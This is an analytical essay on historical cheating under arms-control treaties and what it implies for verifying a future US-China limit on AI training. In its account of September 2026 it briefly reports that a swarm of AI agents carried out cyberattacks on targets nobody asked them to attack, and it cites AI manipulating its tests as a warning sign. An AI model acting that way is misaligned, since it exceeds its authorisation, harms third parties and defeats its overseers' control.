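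Of thirteen earlier statistical studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. The treaty's effect is hard to isolate because states choose whether to join. A government with no interest in nuclear weapons gives up nothing by joining, so members would seek the bomb less often even if the treaty had no effect. Matching reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because governments hide their nuclear ambitions from researchers as well as from inspectors. CSIS considers the result strong evidence if such hidden factors are limited, and notes that they would have to be quite large to reverse it.

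Members also have more reason than non-members to hide a weapons programme, so the figure of 1.14 per cent is probably too low. If researchers know about every non-member's programme but only half of the members' programmes, the members' figure rises to about 2.3 per cent, still far below the non-members' 6.65. The two figures would be equal only if about five-sixths of the members' programmes were unknown, which seems unlikely. Baker points out that a state that builds a bomb usually wants others to know, for deterrence or prestige, and that new governments often reveal what earlier ones did. But failed or abandoned programmes are easier to keep secret.

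Baker mainly reviews how well monitoring has worked for treaties against acquiring nuclear weapons, American and Soviet or Russian arms limits, and test bans. In each group, the strongest monitoring system in wide use has no known major failure, but weaker systems have failed. The IAEA's ordinary safeguards, without the Additional Protocol, missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, weapons research in Yugoslavia, and suspicious purchases by South Korea. In all these cases, the state gave up its programme or others discovered it before the state had a weapon.

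The good record of the strongest systems is only limited evidence that they work reliably, because few states have tried to beat them. Baker finds at most a few serious attempts, all of which the systems detected. But a system that catches only half of all violations has a one in eight chance of catching three out of three. The global network of sensors for detecting nuclear explosions picked up all six North Korean tests, but North Korea was not trying to hide them.

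Baker also writes that no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under safeguards. Iraq's August 1990 plan to make a bomb from its reactor fuel is an exception.

Two analyses published in 2026 use a database of arms control agreements at Uppsala University in Sweden. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by type of oversight. The strictest type let an independent body check what states reported. Under others, states reported on themselves or could only consult one another. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

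Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, looked at 99 verification provisions in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. Treaties with many members used an international body's inspectors 47 per cent of the time. These inspectors relied on remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties did. According to the paper, governments have tended not to request a challenge inspection when a great power protects the suspected state.

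The Uppsala analyses describe what treaties provide for and do not count violations, so they give no rate of cheating. Clean records should be treated with caution, since nearly two in five agreements gave nobody the job of checking for violations. Even the total number of agreements is uncertain. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 since 1713. If researchers knew of, say, 15 broken agreements, that would be 12 per cent of the Uppsala list but 7 per cent of Vaynman's.

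Comparing cheating in treaties with and without inspections could make inspections look less effective than they are. Vaynman argues that states which expect a rival to cheat will sign only if political change in the rival country makes them less sure that it will, and then only with intrusive monitoring. States that already trust each other accept less monitoring. Inspected treaties may therefore include more of the states that are likely to cheat.

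### Cheating under four other sets of limits

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army after the First World War and banned it from having an air force. Allied officers supervised disarmament inside Germany, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) cites British and French assessments that this intrusive supervision worked. But in the 1920s and early 1930s Germany secretly built and tested weapons in the Soviet Union, where the officers could not go. The Allies had withdrawn their supervision by the end of the 1920s, and Hitler announced in March 1935 that Germany was rearming. This largest breach was public, and Britain and France did not use force to stop it. Germany had accepted the limits only because it had lost a war, so its behaviour is weak evidence about treaties that states negotiate freely.

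The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 were freely negotiated, and several parties broke them in small ways. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) reports that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* were each about 20 per cent heavier than announced. Two American aircraft carriers each weighed nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, although the United States relied on a clause allowing extra weight for protection against air and submarine attack. The Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which the paper also lists, did not violate the limits, because Japan began building it in 1937, after they had expired.

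The United States failed to detect most of the Japanese violations, but Coe and Vaynman regard the naval treaties as a partial success because they held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s. Spies could easily count battleships, which took years to build, usually in the open. They had no way to weigh a cruiser, but naval staffs thought a modest excess mattered little. Harold Brown later argued similarly that the violations worth worrying about are the hardest to hide.

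The START treaties have the best record of the four. The first, signed in 1991, cut American and Soviet long-range missiles and bombers by about 30 per cent and their warheads by about 40 per cent. The two sides exchanged data on their weapons and inspected each other's bases. According to Baker, neither side accused the other of a serious secret violation under START or New START, although Russia made several minor or doubtful complaints. The record alone does not show whether the inspections deterred cheating or whether neither country wanted many more weapons than the treaties allowed.

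The INF Treaty's inspections were equally intrusive at first. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount, but inspections under the treaty ended in 2001. In 2014, 26 years after the treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched missile, later identified as the 9M729. American officials believed the tests had started in about 2008, which would make the detection lag roughly six years. Russia denied that the missile broke the treaty, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate, since it found the missile. The monitoring did not give the United States enough leverage to make Russia give up the missile.

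Exposure does not always destroy a treaty or prevent new ones. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, note that the ABM Treaty survived the Krasnoyarsk violation and that the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty while the radar was still standing. They add that few states followed Syria in using chemical weapons or North Korea in seeking nuclear ones. The National Institute for Public Policy sees this tolerance of violations as a weakness, because it lets the United States keep observing limits that its opponents have abandoned. The two views differ mainly over whether a treaty that one side has violated is still useful to the side that complies.

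### Whether high compliance is good news

Many scholars of international law believe that most states keep most of their treaties most of the time. Chayes and Chayes share this view but admit that nobody can prove it. They call it a background assumption, like the opposite claim that states break treaties whenever it suits them. They ask, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey and Jordan against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

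They give three reasons to expect compliance. Governments have limited time, so they follow an established rule instead of reconsidering each day whether it still benefits them. States also shape treaties to suit their interests before they sign. Finally, officials feel some obligation to obey the law, and breaking a treaty provokes more hostility than doing the same thing where no treaty forbids it.

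When states fail to comply with a treaty, Chayes and Chayes think the usual causes are vague wording, a lack of money or skill, and the time it takes to change an economy. Four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits, which work well enough even though many drivers go slightly too fast. They accept that security treaties need stricter compliance because more is at stake.

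Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, three American researchers, accepted that compliance was generally high, but argued that this was because states tend to sign treaties that require little change and so gain little by cheating. They imagine a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals, finds that it makes no more mistakes than before, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has missed that the orchestra switched to easier music. Downs and his co-authors call the amount of change a treaty requires its "depth".

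They illustrate the point with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. A country that raises its tariff alone gains for a while, but the other can retaliate by suspending the treaty. In their model, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. Deeper cuts increase the gain from cheating, *G* in the earlier calculation, so the penalty, *L*, has to rise too, through longer retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

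The history of arms control partly supports Downs and his co-authors. The 1972 SALT agreement froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing numbers, and SALT II would have let nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70 per cent. But the INF and START treaties required much deeper cuts with no special enforcement. Downs and his co-authors reply that these cuts may not be as deep as they look, because the Soviet political system was changing and its new leaders might have cut the weapons anyway. That is plausible, but it makes their theory hard to test, because one could argue in the same way that any seemingly deep treaty that survived without enforcement was actually shallow.

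Chayes and Chayes agree with Downs and his co-authors that states choose terms they expect to keep, and that doubts about compliance can lead to a looser treaty. But Chayes and Chayes recommend clearer rules, technical help and more openness, while Downs and his co-authors think more demanding treaties will need stronger penalties.

The Soviet and Iraqi cases fit the second view better, since all four were deliberate. They do not show that deliberate cheating is common, because a ministry that misses a deadline for lack of staff has little reason to hide it, so such violations are unlikely to appear among secret cases. But Downs and his co-authors worry about agreements that demand a large sacrifice from a state that wants what they forbid. The Biological Weapons Convention was such an agreement for the Soviet Union, and it had no effective penalty. The NPT asks much less of most members,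 and its known violators are among the few that wanted a bomb.

### Why states sign so few inspected treaties

Coe and Vaynman ask why states rarely agree to stop an arms race, even though it costs both sides money and enough inspection would let each see that the other was complying. They argue that this is because inspectors also learn other things. A team that checks a military base for banned missiles, for example, may find out how to attack the base.

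In their model, one state watches another that might arm in secret. Inspections must make detection likely enough to deter secret arming, but must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. Suppose deterring cheating requires a 60 per cent chance of detection. If the inspected state can safely accept inspections that give an 80 per cent chance, the two sides can agree on any level between the two. If it can safely accept only 40 per cent, they cannot reach an agreement, although both would prefer one to an arms race. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

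The interwar negotiations fit this account. Governments could limit battleships without inspections because spies could count them. Civilian factories could quickly switch to making warplanes, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which relied on a British promise of protection.

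The same problem delayed the INF Treaty. In the early 1980s American officials proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories. They later proposed permanent monitoring at a single production site, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two sides signed the treaty once they thought the risk to their secrets was small.

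Coe and Vaynman also offer an explanation for Iraq's obstruction of inspectors in the 1990s. Inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security service that had hidden the weapons programmes, which was also the service that protected his life. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting plots to overthrow him. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even after it had disarmed. Coe and Vaynman think later investigators were wrong to attribute the obstruction to Saddam's wish to deter Iran, though he could have had both motives. Either way, a refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of cheating than American leaders thought in 2003.

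The theory fits the Biological Weapons Convention less well. Satellites could not monitor compliance and there were no inspections, so by this reasoning the two superpowers should not have signed. They probably signed because the United States had already given up its biological weapons and the Soviet Union expected to keep its own in secret.

If Coe and Vaynman are broadly right, existing treaties are also a biased sample because they mostly cover weapons that rivals could watch from outside or inspect at little risk. Their record may therefore make harder agreements look easier to keep than they would be. Daley sees the same risk in inspecting AI, because inspectors who measure a training run could also learn how a laboratory works and how much computing power a country could mobilise.

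### The four cases compared

| | Soviet whaling | Soviet biological weapons | Krasnoyarsk radar | Iraq's nuclear programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | production targets and bonuses | distrust of the United States; lobbying by scientists and officers | a cheaper way to close a gap in missile warning | a nuclear weapon |
| Inspection rights | national inspectors only; foreign observers from 1972 | none | satellites | declared nuclear material |
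| What exposed it | a Russian adviser's speech, backed by secret records | an anthrax outbreak, then a defector | an American satellite | inspectors with wider powers after a war, helped by foreign intelligence |
| Detection lag | about 45 years | 4 years to the first strong clue; 14½ to an inside account | 2 years or slightly more | about 10 years from the decision; 5 from the first enrichment |
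| Military effect | none | potentially large, but no clear plan for use | slight; it never operated | no bomb before the war |
| Consequence | no penalty; the fraud had harmed whales and honest whalers | mostly private protests, then foreign aid | six years of pressure, then demolition | forced dismantlement under UN sanctions |

The detection lags range from about 2 years to 45, so an average of the four would mean little. They are probably also shorter than the typical lag for serious violations, because a violation that is still secret has no recorded lag. But historians may overlook small breaches that another government noticed quickly and settled privately.

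The best-supported pattern is that inspectors who check only what a state declares miss what it does elsewhere. Iraq is the clearest example, and Baker's review adds Iran, Libya and Syria. There is also reasonable evidence that violations are exposed sooner when they involve visible objects or when inspectors have wide access. Satellites found the radar within a few years, spies could count battleships, and inspectors in Iraq forced an admission within two months once they could visit undeclared sites. Iraq had just lost a war, though, so access was not the only cause.

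Penalties were weak in all three Soviet cases, and later experience with North Korea and Syria suggests that this is common. It is less clear that great powers are punished less than other states, because the Soviet cases all involve one government and Iraq suffered mainly for invading Kuwait. Ministries and scientists pushed for Soviet violations to protect their budgets or meet their targets, but this finding also comes from one government and may reflect the Soviet system more than treaty cheating in general.

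The Soviet Union and Iraq were both dictatorships, which fits the common belief that closed societies cheat more, but Weimar Germany was a democracy and also cheated. Dictatorships may instead find it easier to hide a violation long enough for it to become a famous case. The sample is too small to tell these explanations apart.

None of the four violations is known to have changed the balance of power before others discovered it, but this is weak evidence that secret violations are harmless. Iraq's programme was still growing when Iraq invaded Kuwait and the resulting war stopped it. Without that war, Iraq might have had enough material for a bomb within a few years.

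## The argument from past cheating in the AI debate, 2023 to 2026

Opponents of an AI treaty often say that rivals would cheat, but they seldom examine how states cheated in the past. One of the fullest versions of their argument, published in July 2026, does not mention Soviet whaling, the Soviet biological weapons programme, the Krasnoyarsk radar or Iraq. It relies on broader claims about Soviet arms control and interwar Germany, and above all on claims about China's intentions.

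### From the pause letter to draft treaties

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit group, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. A common objection was that Chinese developers would carry on. This objection concerned open competition rather than secret cheating, since China had made no promise to pause.

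Secret cheating became a separate issue once researchers began to draft treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that governments halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until developers can build it safely. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that fears superintelligence would kill everyone, wrote the proposal. In a later post, the team addressed the objection that "China always breaks its word on international agreements!"

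By mid-2026 the objection was familiar enough for people to answer it in passing. In July, Eyes Above The Waves (2026), a personal blog, said that controlling AI is as much in the Chinese Communist Party's interests as anyone else's. The blogger generally despises the party but saw no need to assume that its statements on AI safety were insincere. He still thought both sides would need verification.

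### Dodge and Hochberg on Chinese intentions

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) was published in July 2026. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank critical of arms control, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They wrote the article partly in response to a plan for international cooperation on AI that China's premier, Li Qiang, presented in July 2025.

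In their view, China wants limits on AI because it "intends to cheat" on them. They add that China is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up.

Much of the argument depends on the claim about intent, but Dodge and Hochberg cite no Chinese document, official or defector for it. They infer it from China's wider ambitions and from its record in trade agreements, where they say it accepts the benefits and uses state power to avoid the obligations. The trade record is relevant because China had agreed to those rules. But their one example is an article about the decline of Lucent, an American maker of telecoms equipment.

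China's position behind the United States might motivate it to cheat, but it could also motivate it to comply. A country that is behind might want, and keep, a limit that stopped the leader from moving further ahead.

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that a treaty would bind the United States more than China. They say that American courts and agencies enforce treaties at home, so American companies would more or less obey a limit on AI, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. This is plausible for secret violations, because a hidden American project would depend on the silence of employees who can talk to reporters, Congress and the courts. In September 2026, for example, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the American AI company Anthropic with a public warning about the race towards self-improving AI. A Chinese researcher who did the same would run a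 much greater risk.

### The history they cite

Dodge and Hochberg give three historical precedents, which support different parts of their argument.

| Precedent | Their point | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Versailles | other countries knew of German violations but did not enforce the treaty | good evidence of weak penalties, but from terms imposed on a defeated country |
| Soviet and Russian arms control | an "extremely poor" record of compliance | partly right, but the record varies greatly between treaties |
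| Atoms for Peace, 1953 | civilian nuclear help ended up in weapons programmes | about the spread of technology, not the secret breach of a limit |

The German case is mainly about the penalty for cheating, *L*. If the other countries already knew about the violations, better inspection would not have helped much. An AI treaty could fail in the same way, but the example does not show that a violator could stay hidden.

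For the Soviet record, Dodge and Hochberg refer readers to a 2025 State Department report on Russian violations. The Soviet biological weapons programme would have been their strongest example, though the treaty it broke had no inspectors. They also cite the strategist Colin Gray, who argued that meaningful limits between such adversaries are politically impossible. The good record of the START treaties counts against the argument from past cheating. It is also hard to reconcile with Gray's view, unless the Soviet Union had by then stopped being that kind of adversary.

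They also write that American institutions "precluded any form of cheating" while agreements were in effect. This is slightly too generous, since two American aircraft carriers stretched the weight limits of the interwar naval treaties.

Dodge and Hochberg make the better argument that arms control kept Americans from learning about the weapons it restricted, while an adversary that ignored the rules gained experience with them. The Soviet germ scientists fit this description, because they spent years developing agents that American researchers could study only for defence. A developer that secretly trained a forbidden model might gain a similar advantage over honest rivals, even if inspectors later shut the project down.

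Atoms for Peace was President Eisenhower's programme to share civilian nuclear technology. Its history is a warning against offering advanced AI in exchange for promises of good behaviour. A cap on training would not require countries to share any technology, although inspectors might learn some secrets.

### Whether AI can be counted

Dodge and Hochberg argue that both governments wrongly treat AI as a weapon that a treaty can count and cap. They write that the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning, a fraudulent email campaign at noon and a protein design in the evening, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. The competition is over computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and they think none of these can be inspected or limited. According to a footnote, the AI model Claude wrote most of this part of the article, and Dodge and Hochberg then edited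 it. The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), an opinion piece by Geoffrey Douglas, similarly contrasts nuclear warheads, which have one purpose, with AI, where civilian and military uses can run on the same system.

This is a strong objection to a treaty on how countries use AI. The Biological Weapons Convention, whose bans also depend on purpose, has the same problem. The objection is weaker against a limit on the size of training runs, which would apply regardless of the model's purpose. MIRI's team proposes monitoring the chips, since a few companies make most of them and the machines needed to produce them.

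Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on those companies. They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and talent, and they expect this to work for up to ten years if governments enforce it strictly. If American officials can track chips well enough to deny them to a hostile country, inspectors working with that country's consent should be able to track at least some of them.

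They could reply that the two policies need different levels of success. Export controls that let some chips through still slow China down, but a treaty could fail if a cheater hid enough chips for one decisive project. The MIRI post guesses that inspectors would miss the equivalent of 10,000 to 500,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI processor. Whether a project using those chips could stay hidden is a separate question.

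### Agreements that assume cheating

MIRI's proposal does not rely on the parties trusting one another. The team says it accounted for covert projects from the start and that some chips and research would escape notice. The plan combines inspections with penalties that begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could end with the destruction of a violator's AI infrastructure. The post calls the general attitude "verification at gunpoint". If ordinary inspections left the other parties unsure, they would demand more intrusive ones.

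The threat of force is the weakest part of this plan if the violator has nuclear weapons. An attack on Chinese or American data centres could start a war, and the country under threat would know that its rivals feared this. Iklé's doubt about whether an injured state will accept the risks and losses of punishing a violator applies especially strongly here. MIRI answers that leaders who thought superintelligence was likely to kill everyone would accept enormous risks to stop it. But leaders who believed this would also have much less reason to cheat, since they would expect a successful secret project to kill them too. The plan therefore depends heavily on a shared belief in the danger, which MIRI concedes does not exist today.

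In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) offers a version that requires less agreement about the danger. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School who once headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" for a government to choose to comply. This is the inequality from the first section. If a secret lead is worth 100 to a state and its rivals have an 80 per cent chance of stopping it in time, a penalty above 25 is enough to deter it. If the chance falls to 50 per cent, the penalty must exceed 100.

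Wagman proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or getting better at manipulating its tests, instead of negotiating a permanent limit on the speed of development. When the signs appeared, certain kinds of development would slow or stop. Such an agreement should be easier to reach because a government gives up little by signing it. The temptation to cheat would come later, when a developer was close to a major advance and the agreement required it to slow down or stop.

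Preparing for cheating also has drawbacks. In the newsletter *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and McKeon, who both have experience in nuclear policy, advise AI researchers to avoid worst-case thinking when designing verification. They recall that American planners never stopped worrying about a Soviet first strike, and warn that uncertainty about a rival's capabilities can lead governments into harmful behaviour. Their advice applies to a treaty's opponents as well as its designers. No inspection will satisfy a government that treats every gap in its knowledge as a hidden project, just as inspections in Iraq did not satisfy American leaders in 2003. But Panda and McKeon accept that governments cannot ignore worst cases when the possible harm is very large.

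They also distinguish two kinds of verification that AI writers often confuse. IAEA inspectors check that nuclear activities inside a country are civilian, while the parties to an arms treaty check whether the other side is keeping to agreed limits. In their experience, political obstacles have hindered both more than technical ones. An inspector who confirms that an American company follows its safety rules would be doing the first kind, which would not by itself reassure Beijing.

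### Negotiations as a way to slow a rival

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, James Lewis (2026) writes that China may be tempted to enter talks if it thinks they will hamper American progress. He says that Soviet and Chinese behaviour offers precedents, such as China's proposals in talks on conventional arms, which set thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones.

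Lewis gives no source for the example, which describes hard bargaining rather than cheating, because the other side can see a one-sided threshold in a draft and reject it. Soviet history offers better support. Gorbachev defended the ABM Treaty partly to restrain American missile defence, and Moscow used talks to delay whaling observers and, later, visits to military germ laboratories. These cases show that a government can negotiate to gain time, but the Soviet Union and Russia did so mainly to protect what they already had.

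Prolonging talks would help China only if the United States held back its AI development during them in the hope of an agreement. Lewis himself does not rule out an agreement. He thinks it would need a shared sense of danger, a shared wish to act on it and only a few participants, and he sees little sign that China or Russia is ready for serious talks.

### The calls to slow down in September 2026

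The objection gained political importance on the weekend of 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments, with serious attention to verification.

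Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. The Patriot Post reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did too. Karpf also notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Amodei wrote that any slowdown by democratic countries should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian governments (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). He argued that with a larger slowdown, projects linked to the Communist Party would pull ahead and could dominate democracies militarily.

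According to The Patriot Post, Amodei thinks that a secret violation of an international agreement could dramatically shift the balance of power, so an agreement would have to be highly verifiable or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic. He told CBS News that the two countries could probably agree to ban using AI to make bioterrorism weapons. Amodei shares the treaty opponents' fear that cheating would bring a large advantage, but he concludes that governments should demand verification, whereas Dodge and Hochberg conclude that governments should not negotiate limits at all.

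American politicians were less receptive. President Trump replied that he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge.

AI was nevertheless at the top of the agenda when Trump prepared to meet the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that month, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had urged the two governments to signal at their September talks that they took a slowdown seriously. It noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had spoken in favour of coordinated pacing but neither had formally paused anything.

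The September summit produced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI under human control (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also said the two countries had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no mention of this agreement in the written statements (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, 2026).

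None of this limits how either country trains AI, so neither has yet had such a limit to break. Accusations of breaking an unwritten understanding are also hard to judge, because each side can remember the terms differently.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*) welcomed the incident hotline, supported further coordination with China and wanted to keep American export controls. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, Betz (2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*) reported that Amodei would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. The two statements are compatible if Amodei thinks such a freeze is unachievable.

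In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees with Dario about how much a domestic slowdown can achieve. Lifland thinks that developers need many years to make superintelligence safe and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would first pause AI research, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to it.

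If Lifland is right, a government that rejects a treaty because the other side might cheat has only one alternative, a short slowdown. An imperfect treaty might then be safer, provided that neither side could gain too much by cheating.

### Smuggled chips and copied models

Most of the recent evidence that China would cheat on an AI treaty comes from its efforts to get around American restrictions. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic in testimony to the US Senate, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Dodge and Hochberg give several examples of leaks. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters reviewed Chinese tender documents and found at least eleven organisations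 seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services.

The accusations about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, are more recent. Dodge and Hochberg write that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model this way. The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale".

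Reuters (2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. They have a point, because the technique is common and not in itself illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models, but only by contract. Shultz calls the issue a commercial concern, not a threat to national security.

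These examples differ in who acted and whose rule was at stake.

| Evidence | Who acted | Rule at stake | Bearing on a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip smuggling | traders and buyers | American export controls | shows that chips are hard to track |
| Rented computing | Chinese organisations | American export controls, possibly avoided lawfully | shows that a treaty must cover foreign data centres |
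| Distillation | Chinese AI companies | American companies' terms | weak evidence about the government's promises |
| Cyber-espionage using Claude | a state-sponsored group | other countries' laws | shows a willingness to act in secret |
| Avoiding trade obligations | the Chinese government | agreements China had joined | most relevant, but Dodge and Hochberg document it thinly |

China never promised to obey American export controls, which are meant to hold it back. Almost any country would try to evade such controls, even one that intended to keep its own treaties. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that China would cheat on an AI treaty. The analyst also thinks the chance of seeing smuggling is 90 per cent if China would cheat and 80 per cent if it would not. Evidence of smuggling should then raise the estimate that China would cheat only to about 53 per cent. A secret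 breach of a comparable treaty would be much stronger evidence. If the analyst thought the chance of finding one was 60 per cent if China would cheat and 10 per cent if it would not, finding one should raise the estimate from 50 per cent to about 86 per cent.

Smuggling is better evidence about the chance of detection, *p*. If inspectors do not know how many chips have entered a country unrecorded, they cannot be sure they have found them all. Chinese cooperation would help, but only if the government wanted to find the chips.

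The espionage case involves the Chinese state more directly. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into roughly four. Dodge and Hochberg note that this came only a few months after China had proposed itself as an architect of AI governance. But major powers routinely spy on one another while keeping the treaties between them, so the case is weak evidence of whether China would break a limit it had accepted.

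### Chinese distrust of the United States

The suspicion is mutual. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes several experts who see the American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said that Americans assume other countries will do to them what they would do to others. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned against fear-mongering and confrontation.

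A state newspaper chooses its experts, so the article cannot show what Chinese leaders think in private. But the article's main suspicion has some basis in Amodei's proposal, which would let American companies slow down only as far as their lead allowed while the United States tightened controls on chips. Anthropic's May policy paper, *2028* (2026), calls it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Communist Party. The company also refuses to serve businesses with majority Chinese ownership. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the plan was meant to preserve the American lead. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to reject any agreement that would keep it permanently in second place.

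Dodge and Hochberg think a mutual slowdown would favour China, and the experts in Global Times think it would favour the United States. Both could be wrong, but either country could act on its suspicion without proof. Wagman points out that if Beijing restrained its developers while believing that American laboratories were secretly advancing, it would have every reason to defect. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) adds that an overwhelming American lead might tempt China to act before the lead became permanent.

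China also has reason to doubt how long an American promise would last. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and the INF Treaty in 2019. It withdrew openly each time, and the last withdrawal followed a Russian violation. Leaving the Iran agreement damaged American credibility the most, because the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping its commitments. American AI policy has also changed quickly. In May 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the Biden administration's main rule on chip exports two days before it was due to take effect.

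An open withdrawal does less harm than secret cheating, but it can still leave behind a country that has spent years holding back its own developers. The legal constraints that Dodge and Hochberg describe make it harder for an American government to cheat in secret but would not stop it from withdrawing.

Some Chinese officials may also suspect secret American cheating. In one precedent, American double agents passed Moscow false reports of a continuing American germ weapons programme.

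## Whether a secret AI project would resemble the earlier cases

Suppose the United States, China and most other countries agreed that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train one AI model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals for such agreements, with caps between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. California and the European Union already use figures in this range to decide which developers have extra safety duties, but they do not forbid larger training runs.

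A government could try to break the cap in secret by building a new data centre, using chips that inspectors already knew about, or letting its companies report false figures. Its choice would determine which of the four earlier cases was the best guide.

### The four cases applied to a compute cap

A new data centre would most resemble the Krasnoyarsk radar. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) argues that nobody can hide a site large enough to train a leading model, because it takes up too much space and uses too much power. But the radar's shape and direction also revealed its purpose. A satellite picture of a data centre gives a rough idea of how much computing it can do, but not of what it is computing. Large radars were also rare, so American analysts had good reason to study any new one. By one estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, between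 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts (MW), and nearly all of them have lawful uses.

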